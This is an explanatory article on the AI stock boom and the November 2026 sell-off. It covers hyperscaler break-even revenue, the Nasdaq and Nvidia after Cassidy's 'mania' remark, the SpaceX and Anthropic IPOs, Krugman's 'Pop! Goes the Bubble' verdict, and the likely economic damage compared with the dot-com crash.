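Goldman Sachs estimates that the hyperscalers will need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. That is five times the $60 billion that Azhar estimates for all AI revenue in 2025. If revenue doubled every year, it would reach $240 billion in 2027 and pass $300 billion in 2028. That would be very fast growth, but Nvidia's sales are growing at that rate now.

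But the target may be too low. If the five hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and write it off over five years, those purchases alone will cost them $240 billion a year, before electricity, staff and earlier purchases. To break even on $300 billion, they would need much of the equipment to last longer than five years, or to earn money from other businesses too.

Better AI doesn't guarantee that revenue either. The Bank of England notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could run more cheaply than the leading companies' systems. If customers can get most of what they need from a cheap model, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to cut their prices, and they may struggle to pay for their data centers even as AI use grows.

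## What happened to AI shares after he made the comparison?

AI shares rose, with interruptions, for more than a year after Cassidy called the boom a mania in his Keen On America interview, then fell sharply in November 2026. The Nasdaq composite closed at 19,211 on May 16, 2025, the end of the week he spoke. On December 4, 2026, it closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was still a gain of 26 percent, before dividends.

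### Why the starting date matters

Five weeks before the interview, during the panic over President Trump's tariffs, the Nasdaq had closed at 15,268. Someone who bought the index that day was up 58 percent by December 2026. Someone who bought at the peak in the fall of 2026 had lost money by November 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the index had by then entered a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10 percent from a peak.

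The index would have to fall another 21 percent from its December 4 close before someone who bought in May 2025 lost money. Cassidy gave no date for the crash, so this doesn't refute him. But an investor who sold after hearing him would have missed a large gain.

Nvidia's shares have done worse than the index. The company was worth about $3.3 trillion at the time of the interview in May 2025 and first passed $5 trillion in late October 2025. By November 18, 2026, it was down to $3.7 trillion. Someone who bought shares at the time of the interview had gained about 12 percent, and someone who bought at $5 trillion had lost about 26 percent.

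Nvidia reported a quarterly profit of $22.1 billion in its last results before the interview, and that profit almost tripled over the same period. Its price-to-earnings ratio, based on four times the quarter's profit, therefore fell from about 37 to 14. Either the shares had become a bargain or investors had decided that the profits would not last.

John Higgins of Capital Economics noticed the same pattern across large technology companies in March 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that, judged by valuations, "there's an argument that the bubble has burst," because price-to-earnings ratios had fallen since about October 2025 and were at their lowest since the pandemic. He worried more about another kind of bubble, which he thought was still growing. Share prices still fell hard that November despite the low ratios.

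### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

Three of the most valuable private US companies planned to go public during the boom, and two have. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, went first, in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to Holloway (2026) in *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak*.

SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet, but AI was a large part of its plans. It had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, and Musk wanted to put data centers in orbit, where they would run on sunlight. On December 1, Bloom Energy's shares rose more than 18 percent on reports that SpaceX would power a Texas data center with Bloom's fuel cells, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

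SpaceX shares opened 11 percent above the offer price on June 12, which valued the company at $1.96 trillion and made Musk the first trillionaire (WTOP News, *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire*, 2026). Within days it was the fifth-largest company in the world (ABC News, *SpaceX stock has soared above its IPO price. Here's why*, 2026). By June 23 the shares had lost all their gains since the debut and briefly touched $147.11 (Combs, *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*, 2026). On November 27 they traded at $127.44, 13 percent below that price (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*, 2026). The decline only partly reflects investors' views of AI, because the share price also depends on rockets and satellites.

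Owen Lamont, a fund manager who studies investor behavior, compared the SpaceX sale with the first great American IPO, that of the Bank of the United States in 1791. Buyers paid $25 for a certificate called "script" and owed another $375 over two years for a share in the bank. By August the script had risen to $200, as Lamont (2026) recounts in *America's 250th birthday has Elon Musk and a record IPO*. The full cost of a share had risen 44 percent, from $400 to $575, but the first buyers had multiplied their money by eight. A fall of about 6 percent from the original $400 would have wiped them out. At least eleven funds appeared right after the SpaceX sale to magnify the daily moves of its shares, and Lamont sees in them the same appetite for borrowed money. He says he is not predicting a panic like the one that followed in 1792.

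Anthropic broke SpaceX's IPO record on November 19, when it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed that day at just over $97, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. That gain was modest compared with Netscape's, whose shares more than doubled on their first day.

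Five days later, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They closed at $91.88 on December 4 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*). That was 11 percent above the offer price but 18 percent below the opening price on the first day of trading.

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It is preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. That is less than the $60 billion a year it promised Oracle in 2025. If customers' spending on AI is the real test of the boom, two months without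 growth at one of its main sellers is a bad result, though the period is short and Xinhua reports that OpenAI's newest model had a muted reception.

Anthropic's shares rose 11 percent on the day OpenAI's shortfall helped pull down most other AI shares. Investors may have concluded that customers were choosing Anthropic over OpenAI. If they were right, the shortfall is better evidence of a problem at OpenAI than of weak demand for AI.

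### The fall in November 2026

The fall in AI shares began in earnest on November 5, two days after US midterm elections in which Democrats won and local voters backed limits on data centers. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 4.4 percent. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), investors feared the election would slow data center construction, and also worried about financing, delays and the returns on the spending.

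That day, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in combined value. Nvidia fell 9 percent and its rival Advanced Micro Devices fell 15 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12 percent, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the data center capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028.

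Cassidy had treated the financial mania and the political backlash against AI largely as separate subjects, but in November the backlash helped set off the fall in share prices. A bubble can collapse because investors decide that voters won't let companies build AI as quickly, even if those investors haven't changed their minds about the technology.

Interest rates also hurt AI shares. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December, and the yield on ten-year government bonds was about 5 percent. Higher yields make distant profits less valuable today, so companies whose largest profits lie far in the future suffer most. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 now if investors can earn 4 percent elsewhere, and about $61 if they can earn 5 percent.

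By late November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). Reuters attributed the losses to fears of tougher AI regulation and to expectations about interest rates.

### Krugman's verdict

Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel Prize in economics, declared the bubble over on November 23. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, compared AI shares to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. But he said he was "not quite as confident" as he had been about the housing bubble twenty years earlier. AI is a radically new technology, he wrote, and historical patterns will probably apply, but nobody can be certain.

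Krugman does not think he understands the technology or the markets well enough to forecast AI revenue, so he relied on the "Buffett indicator," the total market value of American shares divided by GDP. At the end of September it was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com bubble. AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the indicator's rise in recent years.

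He considered two ways to justify such a high figure. AI might make the economy grow much faster, but productivity growth is only slightly above its twenty-year average. Or it might shift income from workers to company owners, which he thinks is likely. Even then, the leading AI companies would have to capture the profits, which Krugman calls "a very dubious proposition" because cheap Chinese open-weight models offer most of the same performance. He wrote that the hyperscalers, which investors had valued as future Microsofts, might be future WorldComs.

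The argument about competition is stronger than the one based on the indicator. American companies earn a large part of their profits abroad, so the value of their shares can grow faster than American GDP without a bubble. The indicator also doesn't predict when prices will fall. WorldCom, a telecom company that went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud, is a poor comparison for hyperscalers with other profitable businesses, but a more plausible warning for companies that depend on AI alone.

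### The rebound

Some investors thought the selling had gone too far. "The market is so oversold that a bounce was inevitable," Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group told Reuters on November 27. The Nasdaq rose 2.3 percent that day, and *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) described the week as Wall Street's best in more than a year. By December 1 the index had reached 24,800. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, told Xinhua that when bad news stops producing new lows, "sellers are running out of ammunition."

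Three days later the Nasdaq fell 2.4 percent, erasing most of its gain since November 27. Nvidia lost 7.8 percent after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15 percent to a loss of 7 percent on the news about OpenAI's revenue. But more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), so investors were selling AI shares rather than the whole market.

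Cox's argument explains a rebound, but shares also rebound during crashes. Krugman pointed out in an earlier post, *Warning*, that the dot-com collapse was drawn out and included huge temporary rallies. The Nasdaq rose about 35 percent between late May and mid-July 2000, then lost almost three quarters of its value. A few good days in late November are therefore consistent with either the end of a correction or the early stage of a crash.

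### What the dot-com crash did to the economy

The recession that followed the dot-com crash lasted only from March to November 2001, and GDP fell by well under 1 percent. This fits Cassidy's view that the bust did little lasting harm.

Cassidy is right about the country's long-term output, but workers had a much worse time. Unemployment rose from 4.3 percent in March 2001 to 6.3 percent in June 2003. Employers cut about 2.7 million jobs, and total employment took four years to return to its earlier peak, in early 2005. S&P Global's *Bubble Trouble?* (2025) stresses that the effects varied by region and by type of spending.

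The attacks of September 11, 2001, and competition from Chinese imports also contributed to those job losses. The Federal Reserve softened the recession by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001. Some economists think the low rates that followed helped to inflate the housing bubble. If they are right, the dot-com crash contributed to the harm Americans suffered in 2008.

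### What a similar crash would do now

About 58 percent of American households owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, compared with almost half in 1998. Shares are also worth more relative to the economy, as Krugman's indicator shows, so the same percentage fall would destroy more wealth relative to GDP.

If households hold shares worth 150 percent of GDP and those shares lose a third of their value, the loss equals half a year's GDP. Economists often estimate that people cut their yearly spending by about three cents for every dollar they lose in the stock market, so spending would fall by about 1.5 percent of GDP. Since the richest tenth of households own most of the shares, most people would feel the crash mainly through their jobs.

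Investment would fall too. If companies cut their technology investment by one third, spending would fall by about 1.6 percent of GDP. Other countries would bear part of that loss, because American companies import many of their chips and servers, especially from Taiwan. Even after allowing for imports, the two effects together could cancel most or all of a normal year's growth. Defaults by AI borrowers would add to the damage.

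The Federal Reserve might find it harder to help than in 2001. Inflation is high, and according to Xinhua, traders on December 4 saw a roughly 95 percent chance that the Fed would raise rates the following week. A crash would reduce inflation by weakening demand, so the Fed could change course, but it might wait for evidence while companies were already cutting jobs.

So far there is little sign of harm to the wider economy. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, a surprisingly weak figure, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, partly because people left the workforce. It is too early to take much comfort from this, because the 2001 recession began a full year after the Nasdaq peaked.
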